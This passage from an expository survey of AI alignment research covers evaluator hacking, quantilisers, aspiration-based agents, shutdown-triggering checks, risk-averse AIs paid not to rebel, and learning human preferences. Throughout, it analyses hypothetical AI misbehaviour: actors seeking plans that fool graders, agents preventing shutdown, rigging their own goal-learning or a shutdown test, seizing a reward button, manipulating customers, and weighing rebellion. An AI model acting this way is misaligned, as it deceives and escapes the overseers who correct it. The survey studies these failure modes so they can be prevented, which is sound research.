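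| Safe horizon for world-models | The model and reality never disagree on a ranking by more than τ each | Wrong predictions, but not wrong rewards | The correct reward, and a limit on the error in every situation | A longer horizon, or one badly mispredicted situation |
| Ascription universality | The judge expects a plan to be worth its score, whatever the search does | Mistakes that the search could know about | An overseer who knows everything the judge knows | Reasoning the overseer can't interpret, or a mistaken judge |
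| Bayesian harm bound | The true risk probably never exceeds the estimate | Uncertainty about which listed theory is true | A prior that includes the truth, a cutoff α, and reliable evidence of harm | A missing theory, or errors in computing the estimate |
| Quantiliser's cost bound | Expected hidden cost at most 1/q times the base average | Any cost that is never negative | A base distribution with a low average cost | Harmful base plans, or harm that builds up over many decisions |
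| Correlation bound | A minimum gain in V over the base policy | Any error consistent with the correlation | A base policy, and its true correlation between U and V | An overestimated correlation, or too large a move |
| Regret bound | V close to that of a better policy | Errors with a small mean square on the base distribution | A base distribution, the size of the error, and how well the base covers good plans | Rare errors missing from the estimate, or good plans that are very rare |

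Every row requires something that its theorem can't provide, and this is unavoidable. Let B be the distribution over plans without the search, and P the distribution with it. If P differs from B, at least one plan is less likely under P than under B. If V is 1 for that plan and 0 for every other plan, the search does harm. So no search that changes the distribution can be harmless for every possible V. A useful guarantee has to exclude some possible Vs, and someone has to know that the real V isn't one of them.

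The quantiliser's cost bound holds for every non-negative cost, but it gives a definite limit only once someone supplies the average cost of the base distribution.

Skalse and colleagues' result on finite lists is a more serious challenge. It guarantees that a useful unhackable evaluator exists, without requiring a base distribution, prior, correlation or overseer. However, the proof constructs the evaluator from V, so designers who don't know V can't carry out the construction or check whether the evaluator they have is unhackable.

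Feedback can supply the missing knowledge gradually. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a repair process that ends with an evaluator that is no longer hackable in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense. But the proof that this works requires overseers who make no mistakes in their judgments, so the knowledge comes from them.

Another way to avoid an informed choice is to include every theory a computer could run, and halve a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. The true theory is then on the list as long as it is computable. But if describing it takes 1,000 bits, its prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a 99% guarantee requires the cutoff α to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. With a cutoff that small, the system would keep theories in which almost any action is harmful, so it would probably block everything. People would still have to supply evidence about what counts as harm.

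The strongest counterexample is a task in which a computer can calculate V. If the goal is to prove a particular theorem, and a program checks every step correctly, then U equals V and designers can search as hard as they like, without needing a base distribution or having to trust whatever wrote the proof. Someone still has to state the theorem in a formal language, and a mistake in the statement can lead to a valid proof of the wrong thing. Most tasks have no such statement, but where one exists, it may be only a few lines long, so a person can check it far more easily than an evaluator with billions of parameters.

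## Designs that do not maximise an evaluation

Quantilisers, distance penalties and pessimistic scores all restrain a system that searches for high scores. Some researchers would rather change what the system searches for.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word "satisficing" in 1956 for choosing an option that meets a standard instead of looking for the best one. A satisficing agent accepts any plan whose score U reaches a threshold t. The rule does not specify which acceptable plan the agent takes. If any plan reaches t, the plan with the highest score does too, so a maximiser also counts as a satisficer.

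In the running example, one plan in 10,000 has U = 20 and V = −100, and it passes every threshold up to 20. The table shows what happens if a system draws plans from the base distribution until one passes.

| Threshold t | Chance that the accepted plan is flawed | Mean V |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13% | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4% | −2 |
| 5 | 33% | −31 |
| 6 | 90% | −90 |

A satisficer that samples this way is a quantiliser, with q equal to the share of plans that pass the threshold, so a low threshold is fairly safe. If the system finds its plans in some other way, the threshold gives no protection. For example, a plan picked uniformly at random from all the high-scoring plans a computer could write down might involve building another, more dangerous AI.

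Capping the score doesn't make an agent stop. Suppose an agent gets 1 for making a paperclip and 0 otherwise, and maximises its expected score. It still gains by raising its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worries about an AI that finishes its task and then uses up the world's resources to make sure it measured the result correctly. A satisficer that needs only a 99% chance of success could stop there, but its rule doesn't require it to.

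Agents trained on capped rewards can also learn the wrong behaviour. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports training agents on homeostatic rewards, which an agent receives for relieving a need, such as hunger, with nothing extra once the need is gone. The agents relieved their needs but didn't solve the task, although solving it would have given them more reward in every setting the researchers checked.

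### Aiming for a range

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works with colleagues on agents whose goals have an upper limit as well as a lower one. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of this design. People give the agent an aspiration, a range that the expected outcome should fall within. An aspiration can cover several measurements at once, and the agent has no reason to maximise any of them. For example, an order for ten apples or oranges at no more than a euro each limits both the amount of fruit and the cost.

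Working backwards through its world-model from the end of the task, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it can still reach from every situation. With a single measurement, it then does the following at each step:

1. Pick a candidate action, using any safety criteria the designers like.
2. Shift the target range until it fits within what this action can achieve, shrinking it if necessary.
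3. If the shifted target is now too high or too low, sometimes take a second action that misses in the other direction, so that the average stays within the original range.
4. After seeing the result, adjust the target to what is still possible.

Suppose an agent should bring home about three apples, meaning an expected number between 2.5 and 3.5. It can walk to the market, or take a bus that has a two-in-three chance of arriving before closing time. At the market it can buy zero, three or six apples.

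| First step | Expected totals within reach | Target on reaching the market | Purchase that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0 to 6 | 2.5 to 3.5 | Three apples |
| Bus | 0 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Three or six, with equal probability |

If the agent takes the bus, it has to aim higher to make up for the days when the bus is late. The middle of the original target, 3, is three-quarters of the way from 0 to 4. At the market, the agent therefore aims three-quarters of the way from 0 to 6, so its target there is centred on 4.5. If the bus is late, the only possible total is zero, so the target becomes zero. On average the agent gets 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples.

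Both routes meet the aspiration, so the agent can use another criterion to choose between them. If it prefers predictable results, it walks and always brings home three apples. If it took the bus, it would bring home none, three or six, each a third of the time. A maximiser would walk and buy six, and so might a satisficer that needed at least 2.5.

Dima and colleagues prove that the expected total stays within the target range if the world-model is correct and the range was achievable at the start. This constrains only the average over possible outcomes, so an agent told to return the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose randomly between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right expected temperature. In the running example, an agent could reach an average score of 2 by choosing the flawed plan 10% of the time and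 plans that score 0 otherwise. Its average true utility would be −10, compared with 1 if it chose only plans that score 2.

The upper limit removes the attraction of very high scores, but most of the safety has to come from how the agent picks its actions. One criterion that Dima and colleagues suggest is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried or if it malfunctioned. For a situation s, it is

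H(s) = log Σ exp(H(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions a, and H(s, a) is the unpredictability the agent could still cause after taking a. A room with one exit has H = 0, while a control room with eight switches, each leading to a different known outcome, has H = log 8, or about 2.1. An agent that prefers low values would stay out of the control room unless the task required it. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks.

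Simple safety criteria can cause the extreme actions they are meant to prevent, because they ignore what happens later. Suppose an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can pick or eat up to six a day. If it tries to keep its remaining target away from the limits of what is possible, it picks six apples on each of the first two days. If it tries to keep each day's harvest small, it does nothing for four days, then picks two, six and six. Dima and colleagues recommend criteria that account for later steps, but they advise against strictly minimising even those. A list of safety criteria can be incomplete, just like a learned utility function, so they would have the agent favour safer actions but keep some randomness.

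The method has a Python implementation. Numerical tests on small random environments suggest that the computation needed for planning grows roughly in proportion to the number of measurements. Early experiments with one measurement suggest that an agent could learn the necessary quantities instead of calculating them. These results don't show whether the safety criteria prevent harm.

A reader of the project's work objected that an agent with a modest goal can still come into deadly conflict with people. If it wants only a few trillion paperclips and people would shut it down for making them, its most reliable plan may be to remove their ability to interfere. An upper limit on paperclips doesn't rule out that plan. If the agent expects a 50% chance of being shut down, it can meet its target on average by planning to make twice as many paperclips or by preventing the shutdown.

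In their reply, the project's members accept much of this. They present aspirations as possibly necessary for safety, not as a complete plan. They also want explicit criteria that limit an agent's power and resources at each step. They see the conflict as between the person who set the task and everyone else, so they think the system should refuse such tasks, perhaps by having a human jury approve its plans. That moves much of the problem to the jury, which would have to recognise a harmful plan.

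### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

In 2022, Alex Turner criticised a common design in which one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans and another part, the grader, scores them. Turner's argument runs as follows:

1. The actor's main goal is a high score. It doesn't care about the thing the score is supposed to measure.
2. When the range of possible plans is very large, any grader that people can build will give some bad plans extremely high scores. This includes graders made of people, because some plans contain arguments that mislead them.
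3. A capable enough actor will look for those plans and prefer them to honest ones, because they score higher.
4. Making the grader smarter doesn't solve this if the actor gets smarter too, since the actor can study how the grader works and design plans to fool it.

The conclusion is that such a system contains a part that works against its designers, who must then build another part to defeat it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally intelligent actor.

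The argument is about what a trained agent is trying to do, so it doesn't rule out using scores during training to shape an agent that cares about something other than the score. Turner also accepts that searching for the highest score can be harmless when the grader approves only a few plans that people have already specified.

Turner's alternative is an agent whose values influence which plans it thinks of. Imagine two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about what she would rate as hard work. As this child gets cleverer, it notices that irrelevant things, such as her crush on the gym teacher, raise her ratings, and it starts to exploit them. The other cares about working hard. When friends start talking about a video game before class, this child expects to be distracted and walks away. It compares a few plans but never looks for one that would fool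 its own judgement.

Good values would improve the base distribution, in the sense used for quantilisers. If these values made the flawed plan a hundred times rarer, best-of-100 would pick it once in 10,000 searches instead of once in 100, and the average loss would fall from about 1 to 0.01.

The strongest reply to Turner's argument is that designers also have to get the values right. The mother might raise a child who values difficult challenges instead of hard work, and who takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, if trainers mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward an AI for producing them, the AI may learn to value pictures. It will then put all its ability into making them, without trying to fool a grader. A fair comparison has to weigh the risk of teaching the wrong values against the risk of using a grader that the agent can exploit,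 and Turner's argument mainly covers the second.

Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. Someone can love their mother without exactly the right definition of love, and losing one of many influences on a decision rarely ruins the result. An agent with values also tries to avoid being fooled, while an actor that seeks high scores benefits from fooling its grader. Critics respond that a grader doesn't have to be perfect either, only good enough that the actor can't find its remaining mistakes. They add that the agent itself judges what counts as a mistake. An AI that values diamonds might ask whether slightly impure stones, which are cheaper to make, still count. It would see this as a sensible question about efficiency, though its designers might see it as an exploit.

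An agent that considers only two or three plans isn't necessarily safe, because its safety also depends on where the plans came from. If strong optimisation produced them, they may already exploit the errors in the utility function that a wider search would have found. Otherwise, the agent may not be very capable.

Turner's argument gives a good reason not to make a high score an agent's goal, but it doesn't show how to give an agent the right values. The exchange relied on thought experiments, and neither side compared trained agents that pursue a high score with trained agents that don't.

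### Matching the search to the evaluator

Jeremy Gillen proposes keeping the evaluator but setting the strength of the search according to the evaluator's quality. The quantiliser's bound on expected loss shows how this could work. If the evaluator overrates ordinary plans by ε on average, and designers can accept an expected loss of L, they can have the system sample from the top fraction q = ε/L of plans. With ε = 0.4 and L = 2, that is the top 20%. If a better evaluator halves the error, the system can sample from the top 10% with the same limit on the loss.

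One reader pointed out that some overrated plans will still get through, and that developers will always be tempted to search a little harder. Gillen agreed, but thought developers would be less tempted to change a value of q derived from theory than one picked by hand. They would have to measure ε in either case.

Gillen's other proposal, in *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, adapts the way developers detect overfitting, where a model fits its training data but fails on new data. They test the model on data they held back from training. Similarly, people could describe a goal in more detail than a planner needs and hold back part of the description.

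For example, the goal might be to have hot coffee on a desk within five minutes. The held-back part could require that the building's water and energy use stays normal, nobody hears loud noises, and the number of people in the house doesn't change. The system plans using only the coffee goal, then checks the plan's predicted effects against the held-back part. If the plan fails this check, the system stops and people look for what was wrong with the goal.

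Even an imperfect check could help a lot. In the running example, a search of 1,000 plans picks the flawed one 9.5% of the time, for an average true utility of −7.4. Suppose a check catches 95% of flawed winners and passes all the others, and the system does nothing (V = 0) after a failure. The average then rises to about 1.6. If the system instead drew a fresh set of plans after each failure, about 0.5% of accepted plans would be flawed. But if people keep rewriting the goal until its plan passes, they are in effect training on the held-back information, and the check loses its value.

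A planner that knows about the check could try to get around it. Gillen therefore suggests building the check into the agent's goal: "pursue the goal if people specified it correctly, otherwise shut down." To find out which applies, the agent simulates a planner that doesn't know about the check and tests the plan it produces. The agent should treat the answer as a fact it can discover but not change, much as a patient wants a medical test to be accurate even while hoping for a particular result. As a precaution, Gillen would give shutdown the higher utility, so that if the agent did rig the test, it would do so in favour of shutting down.

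A commenter doubted that this would remove the incentive to interfere, because an agent that would rather have certain plans pass than shut down may try to make them pass. Gillen answered that the conditional goal makes accurate information useful to the agent, so it has no reason to spoil the test. But this requires designers to write "people specified the goal correctly" into the agent's world-model, which Gillen admits could be very difficult. The simulated planner must also get no hint that it is in a simulation.

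Another commenter argued that blocking strange plans also blocks clever ones, since both are unexpected. Gillen replied that a plan exploits the goal only if it violates something people want, so the held-back list should contain only things people want. One item on Gillen's coffee list fails this test, because it requires the agent to use the kitchen kettle, which would rule out a better way of making coffee. The proposal is for an AI whose planner and world-model people understand well enough to modify. Gillen published it without an experiment, to find its flaws.

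### Agents with little to gain from more

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a defence for cases where training has already given an AI the wrong goals. Developers would train the AI to value extra resources less the more it has, so that it prefers a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt to seize power. Unlike a quantiliser, such an AI can still maximise expected utility.

The suggested utility of having wealth w, in dollars, is

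u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

An AI with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, so it would prefer a certain $40. It would still take some gambles, such as a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5.

Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that people would keep a promise to pay it with a probability of 51%. Success can't be worth more than 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5. A promised payment of x dollars is worth more if

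0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which holds from about $394. Paid as a wage, that comes to about 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future money at 10% a year. With the same odds, an AI that valued resources in direct proportion to their amount would demand about 98% of whatever a successful rebellion would win it.

No payment will stop an AI from rebelling if it thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. Forethought accepts that payment would fail with an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning, and hopes that earlier AIs could help prepare for it. A reader asked whether paying AIs would remove useful warnings, since an AI would then rebel only once nobody could stop it. Forethought replied that developers could pay AIs to reveal their real goals, which would give a similar warning without the damage.

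Too much risk aversion causes other problems. A more risk-averse AI might prefer a near-certain $10 from stealing to a larger but less certain payment for work. An AI that cared only about human welfare and was risk-averse enough might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse future. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unrestricted goal of maximising welfare.

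Diminishing returns don't correct a faulty evaluator, because they leave its ranking of plans unchanged. If a system replaces every score U with 1 − e^(−U), best-of-N still picks the same flawed plan. The change matters only when the system compares gambles or weighs the score against something else, such as a KL penalty.

Today's models are far less risk-averse than the proposal requires. According to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 value small gambles about 5% below their average payout, and gambles with an average payout of $10 million about 15% below. GPT 5.6 Sol's discount rises from zero at $10 to about 8% at the highest stakes. By contrast, an AI with Forethought's example utility function would choose $70 over a 50% chance of $20 million.

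Researchers have started training models to be more cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four open models to act as if such a description were always in their prompt. The training used open-ended situations, while in the main test the models chose from a menu of gambles with stated odds. The two Gemma models learned to choose almost as well as they did with the description in their prompt, but the two Qwen models improved much less.

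On tests that changed the format, for instance by hiding the decision inside a longer task, the best versions of the Qwen models chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time. Models trained directly on the menus did so 46% to 57% of the time. For Gemma, training on the menus worked as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test whether it had learned the right degree of risk aversion.

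Earlier experiments found that caution learned from small gambles partly carried over to astronomically large ones. All these gambles were hypothetical, and developers can't safely offer an AI a real chance to take over the world to see what it does. As a side effect, the character training made all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

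## Learning how a utility function should be learned

A system that learns a utility function from people needs a rule that connects what they do to what they want. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that people tend to choose the better of two answers. Any such rule can be wrong. The system could learn the rule too, but it would then need another rule for judging the candidate rules.

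Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, set out this regress in *Learning Normativity* (2020). A company that wants an AI tutor to explain things well might meet it like this:

1. Developers write a formula for a good explanation. It leaves things out, and the tutor finds bad explanations that score well.
2. They train an evaluator on students' ratings instead. This assumes that students rate good explanations highly, but some students reward flattery.
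3. They ask teachers to mark which ratings deserve trust, and train a second model to correct the others. This assumes that teachers judge ratings well, but teachers may favour the methods they grew up with.
4. They could collect judgements of the teachers' judgements, and so on.

Each step adds real information about good teaching, but also leaves people with a new rule to get right.

### Preferences and mistakes

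Behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, so watching people more closely doesn't end the regress. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in every possible situation.

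Suppose a student always watches videos instead of doing practice problems. At least four explanations fit.

| What the student wants | How the student chooses |
|---|---|
| Videos | Picks the most wanted option |
| Practice | Picks the least wanted option |
| Nothing in particular | Watches videos out of habit |
| To learn, which takes practice | Gives in to temptation |

A tutor acting on the first explanation would play more videos, and one acting on the last would help the student resist them. More observation can't show which explanation is right, because for any reward function there is a planner that produces exactly the observed behaviour, such as one that ignores the reward function. Whatever the tutor does, under some reward function that fits the behaviour, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

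When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that this preference doesn't rule out silly explanations of a person's behaviour. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a plain description of it, and the silly ones are barely longer than that description. In one of them, the reward is 1 for whatever the person would do anyway and 0 for everything else, and the person picks the action with the highest reward.

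Favouring simpler programs doesn't even distinguish a reward function from its opposite. If a planner p maps each reward function R to behaviour p(R), and −p maps R to p(−R), then (−p)(−R) = p(R). The pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) therefore produce the same behaviour, and their programs are about equally long.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it must describe the person's mistakes in detail. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include the size of each such effect. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest assumes a programming language in which simple operations, such as flipping a sign, take little code.

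None of this makes preferences unknowable. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". One such assumption might be that a choice people regret was probably a mistake.

It can also help to look at how someone reaches a decision. In one of their examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is playing very confidently. She may want to win money and have concluded from the cards that Bob is probably losing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Someone who could read Alice's reasoning could tell which explanation was right, but only if they knew what each part of the reasoning stood for.

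### Influencing what there is to learn

A system that learns its goal while acting on it can influence which goal it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and treats the first answer as final. Banking is easy and earns a reward of 10 if banking is the goal, while medicine is hard and earns only 1 if medicine is the goal. A child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and who wants the most reward, asks the mother. A penalty of 1 for asking her doesn't change the choice, since 9 is still more than 1, even though the penalty is a pure loss under either goal.

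A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change, on average, which goal it ends up with. An agent with a riggable learning process may also refuse to learn. In a small simulated version of the example, both parents would say "doctor", but an agent that asks neither stays evenly split between the two goals. It goes straight for the banker's money and values this at 4.9, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for taking a step. The agent earns −0.1 by the goal its parents would have given it, but it could have earned 0.9.

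Keeping the average fixed isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its designers want it to try to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap its goals so that it will want its opponent to win. It still has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the learning process isn't riggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

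Armstrong and colleagues propose tying the goal to a fact the agent can't affect, such as the instructions people would have written if they had never switched it on. The agent could forge a note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what people would have written. However, people must define all of this precisely in advance. A learning process that they can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The regress seems to require people to keep correcting the learning rule, but each opportunity to correct it is also an opportunity for manipulation.

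Armstrong and Mindermann show that even a little doubt about which preferences count can make manipulation look worthwhile. Suppose a shopping assistant can use manipulative adverts to change what customers want. It assigns a 99% probability to their original preferences being the ones that count, and 1% to the new ones. Leaving customers alone is worth 10. Manipulating them is worth 9 by their original preferences and 200 by the new ones, which are easy to satisfy. The expected value of manipulation is 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 200 = 10.91, which is more than 10, so the assistant manipulates them.

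### Going meta

Demski discussed such problems with Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, who described a strategy of "going meta". If a system can't work out what people want by watching them, people can label examples of others' behaviour with what each person wanted. The system then learns from these labels how to interpret behaviour. If the labels mislead it, people can move up another level and teach it how to learn from labels. Machine-learning researchers usually study "learning to learn" to speed up learning, but here each level lets people say which ways of solving the problem at the level below are acceptable.

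Chan was mostly suspicious of the strategy. Demski called an early attempt to formalise it "fairly hopeless" but wanted to see what would happen if people took it to its limit.

Nobody can train infinitely many levels separately, so Demski proposes a single learner for all of them. A preference for simple explanations helps in choosing both a utility function and a way to learn one. Likewise, signs of flattery matter in the tutor's answers, in the evaluator that scores them and in whatever trains the evaluator. In Demski's formal model, recursive quantilisation, quantilisers choose the utility function, base distribution and fraction q that other quantilisers use.

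Demski's *Normativity* (2020) argues that the regress is part of what "should" means. What someone should do depends on their goals and beliefs, on how to act when unsure of those goals, and on how to settle doubts about that. Facts about a person's brain can be enough to describe their values, but if someone offers those facts as the final standard for what the person should value, it's always reasonable to ask why.

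A reader objected that a formal system needs some fixed assumptions, so it can't be free to revise everything. Demski compared the goal to a programmable computer, whose hardware is fixed but puts few limits on what its programs can do. An ideal Bayesian learner is more rigid, because although it may consider every theory a computer could run, it can't conclude that Bayes' rule is the wrong way to choose between them. Demski wants a system that can revise more than this learner can, but not everything. People could stop teaching such a system once its uncertainty about what they would approve of roughly matched their own.

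### How children learn a language

Demski models this kind of learning on how children learn a language. They hear other people speak, are corrected, and learn some rules at school. These sources are all informative but sometimes wrong, since people make slips, teachers mark correct sentences as mistakes, and rules have exceptions. Linguists still can't state all the rules of English, yet nearly every child who grows up with it learns to speak it well. A child can also use one source to correct another. Someone who often sees "should of" in messages can learn from books that it should be "should have".

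Learners can outdo their teachers because people recognise mistakes more reliably than they avoid them. A perfect imitator of human writing would never write with better grammar and clearer arguments than any human author, but readers could tell if a language model did.

One reader suggested that the rules of a language are incomplete mainly because languages change. Demski replied that even if English stopped changing today, people couldn't write down everything that makes a sentence correct.

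*Learning Normativity* turns this into nine criteria. The table applies them to the AI tutor.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No perfect feedback | Any piece of data may be wrong | A student clicks the wrong rating |
| Uncertain feedback | People can give weak evidence | A teacher suspects that an explanation is confusing |
| Reinterpretable feedback | The system can learn what feedback really means | "Too hard" sometimes means "I'm tired" |
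| No perfect loss function | No score at any level is safe to maximise | Ratings and exam results both miss part of good teaching |
| Learning at all levels | People can correct answers, scoring rules and ways of choosing scoring rules | A head teacher says that the teachers overvalue exam results |
| Between-level sharing | Lessons carry over from one level to another | Students turn out to reward flattery, so the system checks whether teachers do too |
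| Process-level feedback | People can object to how the system reached an answer | The tutor gives a correct hint that it chose only to please the student |
| Whole-process feedback | No part of the system is exempt | People can also correct the part that checks for flattery |
| Learned generalisation of process feedback | An objection to one piece of reasoning counts against similar ones | People reject a program that guesses ability from names, and the system becomes wary of programs like it |

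Uncertain feedback can take two forms. A teacher might say that an explanation is 90% likely to be confusing, and the system would adopt that figure whatever it believed before. Or the teacher might say only how strong the evidence is. If the system thinks the chance is 20%, and the teacher's evidence favours "confusing" by nine to one, the chance rises to 69%. The second form requires less of the teacher, who doesn't have to know the right final probability.

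Process-level feedback matters because some bad reasoning produces excellent predictions. If people train an AI by pressing a reward button, the most accurate theory of its rewards is that they come from the button. An AI that believes this theory has a reason to seize the button. Feedback on the AI's actions only confirms the theory, so people would have to object to the theory itself.

Such an objection to one program doesn't automatically lower the probability of similar ones. Suppose a Bayesian learner assigns 10% probability to each of two harmful programs that begin with the same code, and 80% to everything else. If people rule out one, the other rises to 11%, because the remaining probabilities must add up to 100%. To lower it instead, the learner would need to treat the objection as evidence about what makes a program bad.

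People also have to understand a system's reasoning before they can criticise it, and Demski expects this to require much better tools for looking inside models. The system must start out interpreting simple feedback in good faith. Even then, running a harmful program to evaluate it could be dangerous.

### Listening and reinterpreting

*Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020) keeps the nine criteria and adds two under reinterpretable feedback. Robust listening means that people can always correct the system. Arbitrary reinterpretation means that the system may completely revise its understanding of what they meant.

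A tutor can take instructions too literally or interpret them too freely, and avoiding one error makes the other more likely. Suppose a teacher tells the tutor to stop giving hints. A tutor that takes every instruction literally won't warn a student who is stuck on a misprinted question, but one that interprets instructions freely might decide that the teacher didn't mean it, and explain away every later complaint the same way.

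Demski's solution is to restart training whenever new feedback arrives. The first stage takes the entire record of feedback literally and rules out candidate systems that disregard it. The remaining systems interpret the record more intelligently and use their interpretation to select the next generation, and so on. If the teacher complains that the tutor ignores complaints, the complaint takes full effect in the first stage, before any system can explain it away. A later stage can still work out that the ban on hints didn't cover misprints.

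Rohin Shah, who reviewed the proposal for the *Alignment Newsletter*, saw a dilemma. If the order of feedback matters, early mistakes could lead the system to misinterpret all later feedback. If the order doesn't matter, the system can't use early feedback to understand later feedback better. Demski answered that restarting avoids both problems, because each stage applies its improved interpretation to the whole record. Shah still didn't follow how this worked, and they left the point unresolved.

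Demski accepts that constant restarts would be impractical. Without them, a partly trained system could start to ignore people on exactly the questions where it is confident they are wrong. Even with restarts, the literal first stage protects people only if later stages preserve what it established, and Demski offers no proof that they would.

### Can people give feedback at high levels?

Shah also doubted that people can judge reasoning about reasoning about reasoning, because they often miss things in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case. Shah asked why the process shouldn't stop at the fifth level if people can't give useful feedback above it.

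Demski replied that the system has to accept feedback at any level but doesn't need to receive it at every level. Advice on how to handle probabilities or recognise manipulation applies to every level. A specific correction can also affect higher levels, because correcting a third-level judgement gives an example of how a fourth-level judge should behave, and therefore of what a fifth-level judge should approve. A neural network that uses the same internal features at several levels would spread the correction further.

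The system could extend the wrong pattern. If people reason badly above the fifth level, a system that imitates them faithfully will too. Demski wants the system to give the answers people would give if they had better working memory, provided that they would regard this as an improvement. The system would have to learn what counts as an improvement from the levels where people reason well.

Shah's alternative was to settle for a good enough way of interpreting feedback. The usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, extends the Bradley–Terry model from two options to any number. It allows for occasional mistakes, but not for mistakes that people make more often than not. If 70% of students choose the same wrong answer over the right one, the model implies that they value the wrong answer more, by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. Demski expected errors like this to become serious in more powerful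 systems.

Shah answered that a simple training rule can produce a model whose understanding is more sophisticated than the rule. A language model trained on simple comparisons could learn to infer what people mean by an instruction. Today's chatbots do this routinely, which supports Shah's point. But a model that understands what people mean may still optimise for what its training rewarded.

Shah also proposed a safe fallback with a growing list of approved situations. A classifier decides whether the current situation is on the list. If it is, the system acts normally. Otherwise, it follows a simple policy that people already trust. For example, the tutor might handle arithmetic and grammar but pass a student who seems distressed to a teacher. People add to the list as they test the system. When the method stops working well, the result should be a tutor that hands over too many students,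 which developers can notice and fix.

This doesn't end the regress, because people still have to teach the classifier what belongs on the list, and the rule for learning that could be wrong. But it does make many errors less serious, because wrongly rejecting a situation only reduces usefulness somewhat, as long as the fallback is safe. People need to test most thoroughly for wrong approvals, which can still be dangerous.

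The deeper disagreement was about how far a method has to scale. Shah didn't think one method has to work for arbitrarily capable systems, because developers could inspect each system, test it in hypothetical situations and use earlier systems to help, then improve their methods before building the next one. Demski worried that a system might turn out more capable than its developers realised. GPT-3, for example, could imitate many kinds of writers, so its ordinary output understated what it could do, and checks designed for its apparent ability might fail.

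Demski conceded that the programme might not help with several of the most important alignment problems. If developers can improve their methods step by step, as Shah expects, learning at all levels could be one of the tools they eventually use. Shah's plan is easier to start on and doesn't require solving the general problem first, but it relies on people noticing each failure in time.

### Treating feedback as communication

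John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggests starting from the fact that people who give feedback are trying to tell the system something. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020) explains this with a game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, and wants Bob to know which. The rules allow only three messages.

| Message | Taken literally | If Alice chose it to be understood |
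|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, equally likely | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, equally likely | Square |

Bob can reason that Alice would have said "round" if the object were the circle, so "red" must mean the triangle. The square's only truthful message is the one about the pipe. Bob starts with the literal probabilities. He then updates on the assumption that Alice chose the message that makes him most confident in the right object, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing, which takes one update here.

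An AI could treat feedback, training data and even its own source code as messages of this kind. If a programmer accidentally typed a minus sign that rewarded the tutor for confusing students, the tutor could work out that nobody would have meant this. Designers would then only have to get the code and the model of people nearly right, because the system could correct small errors in both.

This is also the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Someone who wants to be understood won't usually ask for the opposite of what they want, so the assumption makes some of the sign-flipped explanations much less likely.

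The idea leaves many problems unsolved. People don't choose their words as carefully as Alice, so the system needs a realistic model of how they communicate. Many other codes would work in the game if both players knew them, so the assumption doesn't determine a unique meaning. Wentworth says the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment, because designers still have to point the system at human values in the first place. And if the system can override everything it starts with, nothing fixed remains to correct it if it starts too far from what people meant.

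Demski agreed that recursive quantilisation lacked such an account of communication, but didn't want to build in a particular one that the system could never outgrow. Wentworth largely accepted this objection and said there was essentially no theory of how a system could move beyond its first model of communication.

### Learning how people want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner's essay series *Reducing Goodhart* (2021) questions whether there is a single true utility function to find. Steiner starts from the fact that people are physical systems. Their preferences are part of the models we use to understand them, and different models can fit the same facts. For example, we can model a reluctant addict as wanting heroin, or as wanting to quit but having a craving that gets in the way, and both models can predict the same behaviour.

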